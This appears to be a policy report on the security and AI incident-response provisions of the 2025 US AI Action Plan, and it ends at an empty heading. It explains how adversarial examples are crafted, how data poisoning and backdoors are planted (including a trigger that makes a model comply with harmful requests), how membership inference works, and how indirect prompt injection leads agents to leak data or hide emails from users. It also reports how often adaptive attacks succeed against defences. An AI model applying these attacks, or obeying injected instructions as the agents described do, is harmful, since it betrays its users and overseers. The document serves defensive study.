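# Secure-by-design AI and federal AI incident response in America's 2025 AI Action Plan

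## What the plan asks for, and of whom

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House on 23 July 2025, is the Trump administration's main policy document on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its 23 pages are about growth through fewer rules for developers, quicker permits for data centres, and more exports of American technology. Three short sections near the end of the second of its three parts, less than two pages in all, cover defending AI systems against attack, building them securely from the start, and preparing the government for AI failures. These sections contain eight recommended actions for federal agencies to carry out.

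President Trump ordered an AI action plan in January 2025. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), officials put it together over 180 days and adopted many ideas from more than 10,000 responses to a public request for information. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser.

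The plan has three "pillars": innovation (fifteen headings), infrastructure (eight), and international diplomacy and security (seven). This report concerns the last three infrastructure headings, which come after those on the power grid, chip factories and the training of electricians. The third pillar, despite having "security" in its name, is mostly about export controls.

The plan lists these measures as "Recommended Policy Actions", and none of them is law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the plan introduces no new statutory obligations, though the firm expected it to shape regulation and federal purchasing. CSET also pointed out that these are only proposals, limited to the tools the federal government already has.

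The eight actions have no deadlines, and only one provides for requirements, which would bind agency officials. By contrast, the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that the head of the Office of Personnel Management "shall" expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. Trump signed three executive orders to coincide with the plan's release, turning parts of it into instructions, but none covered the security headings. By CSET's account, they dealt with data centre permits, technology exports and ideological bias in language models.

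The plan attaches no sum to any action, and only Congress could appropriate new money, so agencies had to start with their existing staff and budgets.

### Some terms, and three situations that look alike

The plan has no glossary, but its security headings rely on terms with fairly settled meanings in computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. A threat is anything that might exploit or trigger that weakness, such as a criminal group, a hostile intelligence service, or a careless employee. An incident is the harmful event itself.

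A company might use an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal, to read its incoming email. If a stranger can get the agent to obey instructions hidden in a message, a technique called prompt injection, the agent has a vulnerability. The people who send such messages are the threat. If the agent reads one and forwards the customer list to an outside address, the company has an incident.

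Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. Incident response is the work of preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and reporting harmful events. Agencies set out much of this work in playbooks, which are written procedures that responders follow during an incident. Secure-by-design means building security into a product from the start instead of adding it after a breach. For an AI system, this covers the code, where the training data came from, who could have altered that data, and what the model can access when it is running.

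People use "AI incident" for at least three situations, and the plan switches between them within a page. For example, a water company might rely on an AI model to set its chlorine doses.

Data poisoning is an attack on an AI system. For example, someone tampers with the company's stored sensor readings, and the model learns from the corrupted data and begins to get the doses wrong.

In an attack carried out with AI, a criminal uses a language model to write the code that breaks into the company's billing computers. The dosing model has no part in it, so the same attack could happen to a water company that had never bought an AI product.

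The remaining situation involves no attacker. A drought changes the river's chemistry in a way that the model's training data didn't cover, and the model sets a dangerous dose while working exactly as installed. An agent that exceeds its instructions and damages something also belongs here.

Each case needs a quite different response. After data poisoning, responders have to find the altered records and probably retrain the model, since removing the intruder doesn't undo what the model learned from the bad data. The billing break-in calls for ordinary intrusion response, perhaps at a faster pace. In the drought case there is no intruder and nothing odd in the access logs, so a team that starts by looking for a break-in may lose hours when it should be switching the model off and returning to dosing by hand. On the first day, the drought case may look identical to the poisoning, because in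 both the dose is wrong and nobody knows why.

Some cases fit more than one category. The email agent above was the target of an attack, but the damage came through access its owner had deliberately given it.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the plan's emphasis on secure and reliable military AI, and similarly named unexpected failures and attacks by rival states as separate risks to guard against.

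### The agencies

Six bodies do most of the work under these headings.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance, and has no power to police companies.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside NIST, tests AI models and deals with the companies that make them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced in June 2025 that he would form it out of the US AI Safety Institute, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.
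- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water and hospitals whose failure would endanger the public.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, helps civilian federal agencies defend their networks and advises infrastructure owners on defending theirs.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets standards for them.
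- The Defense Department runs the armed forces, with their networks and weapons, and writes its own rules for using AI. The June 2026 order has "Secretary of War" as the title of its head.

### The three headings and their eight actions

"Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity" opens with attacks carried out with AI. As models get better at writing software, they become more useful to both attackers and defenders, and many infrastructure owners have little money for defence. In response, the White House first proposes defensive AI tools. A second paragraph turns to attacks on AI systems, because operators who adopt those tools also give attackers a new target.

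That paragraph contains the most demanding sentence under the three headings. It calls for every use of AI in safety-critical or homeland security work to involve systems that are secure-by-design, robust and resilient, and equipped to detect shifts in performance and warn of possible data poisoning or adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave). None of the three actions listed beneath it would bring this about, because they all concern guidance and information sharing.

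The guidance action is also loosely worded. It covers "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats", which could mean threats to AI systems or threats from people using AI. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, took the phrase to include hackers' use of AI in attacks.

"Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications" deals only with attacks on AI systems. The White House names data poisoning and privacy attacks, in which someone extracts the data a model was trained on, and accepts that the government has a responsibility to protect the AI it relies on, "particularly for national security applications". The section's two actions are limited to national security, with one for the Defense Department and the other for the intelligence agencies. It assigns no action to civilian agencies, such as one that buys an AI system to process benefit claims.

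Under the intelligence action, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would publish a standard for AI assurance under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the intelligence agencies' directive on AI. AI assurance is testing and documentation that give grounds for trusting an AI system in a given use.

"Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" calls for planning so that "if systems fail" the effects on critical services stay small and "response is imminent" (presumably "immediate"). Whether this covers failures with no attacker is open to dispute, and CyberScoop, for one, described the heading as being about cyber incidents. The White House wants AI added to existing incident response doctrine for both public bodies and companies, and does not propose a separate system for AI.

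| Heading | Recommended action | Lead agency | Product expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | A centre that circulates AI-security threat information across infrastructure sectors |
| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Advise companies on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | Guidance, which DHS then keeps up to date |
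| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Share AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies with the private sector, as appropriate | None named | A consolidated process that uses existing channels for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Secure-by-design AI | Continue refining the Defense Department's Responsible AI and Generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits | Defense Department, with NIST and ODNI | Revised versions of those documents |
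| Secure-by-design AI | Publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | ODNI, in consultation with the Defense Department and CAISI | An Intelligence Community Standard under Directive 505 |
| AI incident response | Work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the practice of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities that cover AI |
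| AI incident response | Modify CISA's Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks to take account of AI | None named; the playbooks are CISA's | Revised playbooks with a duty to consult AI and privacy officials, then matching changes in each agency's own |
| AI incident response | Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information while carrying out Executive Order 14306 | Defense Department, DHS and ODNI, in coordination with four White House offices | None specified |

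The technical capabilities in the NIST action include "fly-away kits", the portable equipment a response team takes to the site of an incident. The playbook action would require Chief Information Security Officers, who run computer security in each agency, to consult their agency's Chief AI Officer, its senior privacy official, CAISI and others "as appropriate". Executive Order 14306 is a general cybersecurity order that Trump signed in June 2025, some weeks before the plan came out.

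The plan names no lead for two actions. This hardly matters for the playbooks, since CISA owns them. It matters more for sharing information about vulnerabilities with companies, because several agencies hold that information and each could reasonably wait for another to start.

About half the items on the list would produce something an outsider could check: a centre, DHS guidance, an intelligence standard and a new edition of the playbooks. The others are activities without an end point, so it would be hard to show that the Defense Department had failed to "continue to refine" its toolkits, or that three agencies had not encouraged sharing.

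Three of the eight actions overlap, since all involve sharing information about threats or vulnerabilities. They appear under two headings and have different leads, and the White House did not explain how they should fit together. CAISI has a role in four of the eight actions, as partner, adviser, joint lead or the office that responders consult.

Other parts of the plan cover related work. Under the first pillar, the White House recommended a research programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, arguing that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws, among other things. The second pillar includes an action on technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centres. These measures could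 all make failures rarer or easier to understand, but none of them sets out how an agency should respond after a failure.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

Anyone who follows these actions into late 2026 will see "superintelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Trump told federal departments and agencies to make the change in an executive order signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

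Agencies have followed it unevenly. In October, an internal State Department cable applied the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records alone, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still used "AI".

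By October, NIST had renamed CAISI to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page presents the office as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial "SI systems". Its guidance on incidents is now titled "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", so a search for "AI incident response" may well miss it.

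The new word can also be misleading. Among AI developers, as Giella notes, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In a federal document written since the order, it may mean any system that officials would have called AI in August, regardless of its capabilities. This report keeps "AI" and "CAISI" because the plan uses both terms and the older statutes use "AI".

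## How AI systems are attacked, and how far they can be hardened

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan names three kinds of attack on AI systems in its security sections: adversarial examples, data poisoning and privacy attacks. None was new. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published that March, sets out NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, which sorts them by when the attacker strikes, what the attacker wants, and how much the attacker knows and controls.

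Attackers can corrupt what a model learns during training, but once the system is in use, they have to work through the inputs it receives. They may aim to make the system useless to everyone (an attack on "availability"), make it give particular wrong answers ("integrity"), or extract confidential information from it ("privacy").

The White House used the term "adversarial inputs" more loosely than NIST, listing data poisoning and privacy attacks as classes of it. In NIST's scheme, poisoning happens during training, and a privacy attack may consist of ordinary queries. The difference matters in practice because a filter on incoming queries doesn't fix a model that has already learned from bad data.

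The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks. It excludes flaws that make a system fail without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it does not cover the water company's drought.

### Adversarial examples

Attackers can fool a model with inputs that often differ too slightly from ordinary ones for a person to notice. Some attacks also work in the physical world. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed eyeglass frames.

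A simple model shows why small changes can have such large effects. Suppose it inspects 100-by-100-pixel photographs of a valve, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "sound" and a negative one means "faulty".

An attacker who knows the weights can brighten each pixel that has a positive weight and darken each one that has a negative weight, or the reverse. If every pixel changes by 0.02 and the average size of a weight is 0.01, the small effects all add up in the same direction:

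change in score = 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2

A faulty valve that scored −1.5 now scores +0.5 and passes, though no pixel has changed by more than 2% of its range. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, noise typically moves the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000, or 0.02. Knowing which way to change each pixel makes the attack a hundred times stronger than noise, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs.

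Modern neural networks are not linear, but an attacker who has a copy of one can calculate how its output responds to each pixel and alter the image accordingly. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers who can only send queries and read the answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and then use that attack on the real one.

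Criminals seldom seem to use mathematical methods to craft their attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Data poisoning

Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse, while subtle poisoning changes its behaviour only in a few cases that the attacker cares about. A common subtle form is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a phrase or a small mark on an image, appears in the input.

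Systems that keep learning after release are the easiest targets. Microsoft had to withdraw its Tay chatbot less than 24 hours after its release in 2016 because of what it had learned from users. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter. Systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment have a similar weakness, because operators often retrain them as the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who feeds in false readings during retraining can teach such a detector to treat a later attack as normal.

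Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a large language model's training data to poison it. This made bigger models look safer, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

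The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

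The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 0.1%, a share that earlier researchers had used, would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished model with a smaller set of examples. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage of the data, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This result may be the more relevant one for federal agencies, which are more likely to adapt a model they have bought than to train one from scratch.

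The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other backdoors or larger models. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker might need more documents. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study still undermines the idea that a large volume of clean data is enough to protect a model.

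### Privacy attacks

An attacker can learn about a model's training data without breaking into the computer that stores the data. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease.

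The simplest version relies on models' tendency to do better on examples they have seen before. Developers measure a model's error on an example as its "loss", which for a classifier is often −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. Suppose the average loss on the training records is 0.05. If the model gives the right answer for Ms Jones's record a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02, which is below the average, so the attacker guesses that her record was in the training set. For Mr Smith's record, the probability is 0.70 and the loss is 0.36, so the attacker guesses that it was not. Some guesses will be wrong, because a model can have a low loss on an easy record it has never seen.

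Other privacy attacks reconstruct parts of the training data, estimate facts about the data as a whole (such as the share of people in it with a sensitive characteristic), or copy the model itself. Copying is often a first step, because an attacker can use a close copy to prepare adversarial examples at their own pace.

### Prompt injection

The plan's three security headings do not mention prompt injection, the attack used against the email agent in the earlier example. The White House did ask for protection against "spurious or malicious inputs", which is broad enough to include prompt injection, and NIST's taxonomy covers it at length. But an official who worked only from the plan's examples would miss the attack that matters most for agents.

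A language model receives its owner's instructions and the emails or web pages it is reading as one run of text. Developers train models to put the owner's instructions first, but this is a learned tendency, and no hard barrier separates commands from data. Injection can be direct, when the attacker types to the model, or indirect, when the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later. Indirect injection requires no account or password, so anyone who can email the agency can try it.

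The victim of an attack may never find out about it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal-looking summary.

### What the defences can do

The first defence against poisoning is data provenance, which means keeping a record of each source and each change, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters a file. A matching fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone registered it, and the file may already have been poisoned by then. Responders can also use the records to trace a poisoned model back to the bad data. Developers can screen the data for records that look out of place, too.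 Vassilev and colleagues found that screening works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy, which is discouraging given the figure of 250 documents.

Adversarial training is the main practical defence against adversarial examples. Developers attack their own model during training and add the successful attacks to the training data, labelled with the correct answers. This makes the model harder to fool, but training takes more computation and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually falls. The protection depends on how strong the developers' own attacks were.

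Randomised smoothing is unusual in that it comes with a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues gave it the guarantee that people now use. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the model gives the winning answer on a share p of noisy copies (more than half), then no change to the input smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

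R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the lower share p of a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The attack on the valve photograph changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, a distance of 0.02 × √10,000, or 2. The guarantee does not cover a change of that size, even though a person would hardly see it. With the same noise, the guarantee would cover it only if the model gave the same answer on more than 99.99% of the noisy copies. Doubling the noise would be enough if p stayed at 0.99, but the noise would then be as large as the whole brightness range. It would obscure most pictures, and p would fall.

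Within its radius, the guarantee holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. Such guarantees are rare in this field, but this one does little against prompt injection, because a planted instruction is not a small numerical change.

Differential privacy offers a comparable guarantee against membership inference. Developers add carefully measured randomness during training, so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's record. Formally, for any outcome and any one record,

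probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two swapped. A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by only about 11%. But more randomness makes the model less accurate, so organisations often settle for a large ε. As Vassilev and colleagues note, the 2020 US census release used 19.61. Taken literally, that allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million, which is hardly a guarantee at all. The real leakage is probably much smaller, because the formula describes the worst case, but nobody can read it off the formula. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend testing as well, for instance by planting made-up records in the training data and checking whether they show up in what the model produces.

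For agents, a more promising approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit each agent's privileges to the tools and data its task requires. For example, the email agent might be able to read messages and draft replies, while software outside the model stops it from sending anything to a new address without a person's approval. A planted instruction to forward the customer list would then fail even if the model followed it. The drawback is that an agent saves its owner less time if it often has to ask permission.

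### How well defences against prompt injection hold up

Many of the encouraging results come from tests with a fixed list of known attacks. Real attackers change their approach when something fails. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported that attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. (Some of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get round the model's rules.)

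Dziemian and colleagues, who included CAISI staff, tested 13 models, mostly of the 2025 generation, against human attackers in a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants' task was easier than that of most real attackers, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause.

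These are rates per attempt, so even a low one can leave a high risk if an attacker keeps trying. If each try had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who made 200 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeated tries clearly improve an attacker's chances in some settings. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

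Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers would try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

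Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the problem remains unsolved for many other models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Changing what an agent told its user was easier than making it act. Against Sonnet 5, attacks meant to alter something in an application succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those meant only to alter the agent's answer.

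In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) published *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for attacks in 100 scenarios. The figures below give the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted the attacks.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 tries |
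|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon showed no failures against the weaker attacker, but it failed in a third of the scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself with more tries. An agency that tests a system this year therefore learns only how well it resists this year's attackers. The last three models in the table, which have openly downloadable weights, had almost no resistance.

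Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models, so a finished product should do better. They also used harmless goals, such as logging a health reading nobody had asked for, and a model may well follow a harmless instruction but refuse an obviously damaging one. The researchers argue, however, that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps to do real damage. They tested no Claude or GPT models, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's figures for Opus 5.

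Defences outside the model have held up better so far than defences inside it, but the evidence is thinner. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Progent, a system that limits an agent's privileges. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a messaging application and 19% in a banking one without Progent, compared with an average of 4.2% across three applications with it. An attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, the researchers tested only one such attack, made by hand, on a fairly weak model, and they call the contrast with defences inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive".

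*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for direct injection. Every defence that depended on the model's judgement eventually failed, the strongest after roughly 250 rounds. A filter that checked the output before it left the system allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such filters suit cases where the owner can specify exactly what must not get out, but are less help when the harm is a badly chosen action or a misleading summary.

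The companies that sell these systems do not promise to eliminate attacks. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Kurakin and colleagues likewise advise against relying on a hardened model alone. For a federal buyer, an agent's permissions are therefore at least as important as the choice of model, and any standard requiring secure-by-design AI would have to cover both.

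### Watching for changes in performance

Since no defence is complete, operators also need to be able to "detect performance shifts", as the White House asked. In the simplest version, the operator regularly samples recent cases, finds out the right answers, and compares the model's accuracy on them with its earlier accuracy.

Suppose a model has long been right 95% of the time, and on the latest 1,000 labelled cases it is right 92% of the time. Some variation is normal. If the true accuracy were still 95%, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, would be

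√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. A fall of three points is more than four standard errors. Chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 samples, so the operator can be fairly sure that something has changed.

The calculation assumes that the old figure of 95% is exact. If it also came from only 1,000 cases, it has its own margin of error, and the gap shrinks to about 2.7 standard errors. That would still be worth investigating, but an operator who checks every day would occasionally see a gap that large by chance. With 100 new cases instead of 1,000, a fall of three points would be almost no evidence of a real change.

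Someone also has to supply the right answers. The water company can measure the chlorine in its water within minutes, but an agency that uses a model to pick out suspicious cargo can check only the containers it opens, and may never find out what it missed. When answers come late, operators can watch for changes in the model's inputs or outputs, though these changes may be harmless.

Monitoring of this kind is good at catching crude poisoning because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in its standard performance figures. But if a backdoor's trigger appears in one case out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably not contain it, and the accuracy will stay at 95%. A single well-chosen adversarial example or one poisoned email would probably go unnoticed too. The alerts that the White House wants for poisoning and adversarial examples would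 need other tools, such as checks on who changed the training data and logs of what the system received and did.

When the alarm does go off, the operator can't tell from it whether an attacker is responsible. Either the drought or the tampered sensor records could take the dosing model from 95% to 92%. A slow decline that follows the weather may suggest drift rather than sabotage, but a patient attacker could imitate it. To find the cause, responders have to compare the stored data with its fingerprints and go through the access logs.

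Past cases suggest that most AI incidents don't involve an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation by Brennen (2026) for the investment firm In-Q-Tel, cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. The analysis probably undercounts attacks, since successful ones may never be made public, and it predates today's agents. It still gives responders a reason not to assume that every incident is an attack.

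Brennen also warned that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. During that time the operator has to decide what to do without knowing the cause, which is awkward both legally and practically. Brennen advises writing a short-term containment plan before any AI system goes into use, setting out what will happen to the system during an investigation.

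## Turning secure-by-design into requirements for civilian, defence and intelligence systems

The plan calls for secure-by-design AI without explaining what a developer would have to do. The phrase comes from ordinary software. CISA began a secure-by-design campaign in April 2023 by publishing principles with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from six other countries. CISA objected that software makers were selling products with well-known kinds of flaws and leaving customers to install patches, change default passwords and pay extra for security logs. Small hospitals and water companies often do none of these things. CISA wanted the makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about their own flaws, and have senior executives answer for the results.

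In May 2024, 68 software companies signed a CISA pledge with seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords and publishing a policy on how outsiders can report flaws. They promised to try to show measurable progress within a year. The pledge is voluntary, and CISA can't fine a company for failing to act on it.

In August 2023 CISA argued that AI systems are software and should be secure by design, like other software. That November, CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from more than a dozen other countries published guidelines on secure AI development.

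### What carries over from ordinary software

Most of an AI system is ordinary software, including the web page where a user types, the database behind it, and the accounts and passwords. The older advice applies unchanged to those parts, and some of it also suits the AI parts. A company that sells an email agent can ship it with permission to read and draft but not to send, so that a careless customer starts with the safe setting. It can also include detailed logs in the basic price and give researchers an address for reporting attacks that work.

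The difficulty comes with one of the pledge's more ambitious goals, making whole classes of vulnerability rarer. CISA's standard example is SQL injection, an attack on databases. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by pasting whatever a visitor types into the command "find the records where the name is ___". A visitor who types a fragment of database code instead of a name can change the command so that it returns every patient's record. A programmer can fix this by making the website send the command and the name to the database separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, even if it looks like code. The repair may take an afternoon. Afterwards no attack of this type works through that field, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code.

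Prompt injection also mixes instructions with data, but a language model has no separate slot for data, so further training can make successful attacks rarer without ruling them out. Retraining can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, so the developer has to repeat the other tests. No reviewer can confirm that the vulnerability is fixed by reading the model's billions of parameters.

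Distributing the repair is also harder, because a customer who has fine-tuned an older copy of a model has to redo the fine-tuning on the new version.

For now, secure-by-design AI mostly means limiting the damage a flawed model can do. Because the buyer decides what the model may access, this gives the buyer more responsibility for security than CISA intended for ordinary software.

### What NIST tells developers

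NIST has three sets of guidance on securing AI systems, and has finished only one of them.

NIST finished *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, and "dual-use" ones could also serve dangerous ends.) In its presentations, NIST describes the document as a version of its Secure Software Development Framework, a general list of good practice for programmers. It recommends that developers control who can read or alter a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. It also recommends that they record where the training data came from, check it for signs of poisoning or tampering before using it, and include adversarial examples in training and testing. The practices cover building a model and fitting it into other software, but not running the finished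 system. NIST wrote them under an executive order from President Biden. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the document.

The Cyber AI Profile is meant for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. It adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security results that organisations should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of the software they run. For AI, that inventory would need to cover models, their data sets, and the accounts and permissions that agents hold. NIST groups the advice under three aims: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks carried out with AI. A power company with no AI products of its own would still need the advice on thwarting AI attacks.

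Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft, which NIST opened for comment from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The control overlays could matter most to federal agencies. Agencies already have to protect their systems with controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards such as locking an account after repeated wrong passwords. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. If NIST finishes the AI overlays, agencies' security staff could apply them within a process they already follow and auditors already inspect.

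NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page lists five proposed use cases: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until 20 October 2026. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. NIST (2026) asked for comments on the outline's proposed structure, its level of detail and which further controls to add. By late October 2026, the project page listed no full draft for any use case.

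The White House did not ask for these overlays in any of the plan's eight actions, and NIST created the project's page on 10 July 2025, about two weeks before the plan came out. The White House can therefore take little credit for the overlays, though they come closer than any of the eight actions to what it asked for in civilian systems.

Agents are the most obvious gap, since two of the five use cases concern them and NIST has published no draft controls for either. On 1 May 2026, CISA, NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of four allied countries issued guidance on agentic AI. Like the CISA pledge, the guidance is advice, so an agency that buys an agent may follow it but would need some other rule to make its supplier do so.

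### One control, from catalogue to engineering task

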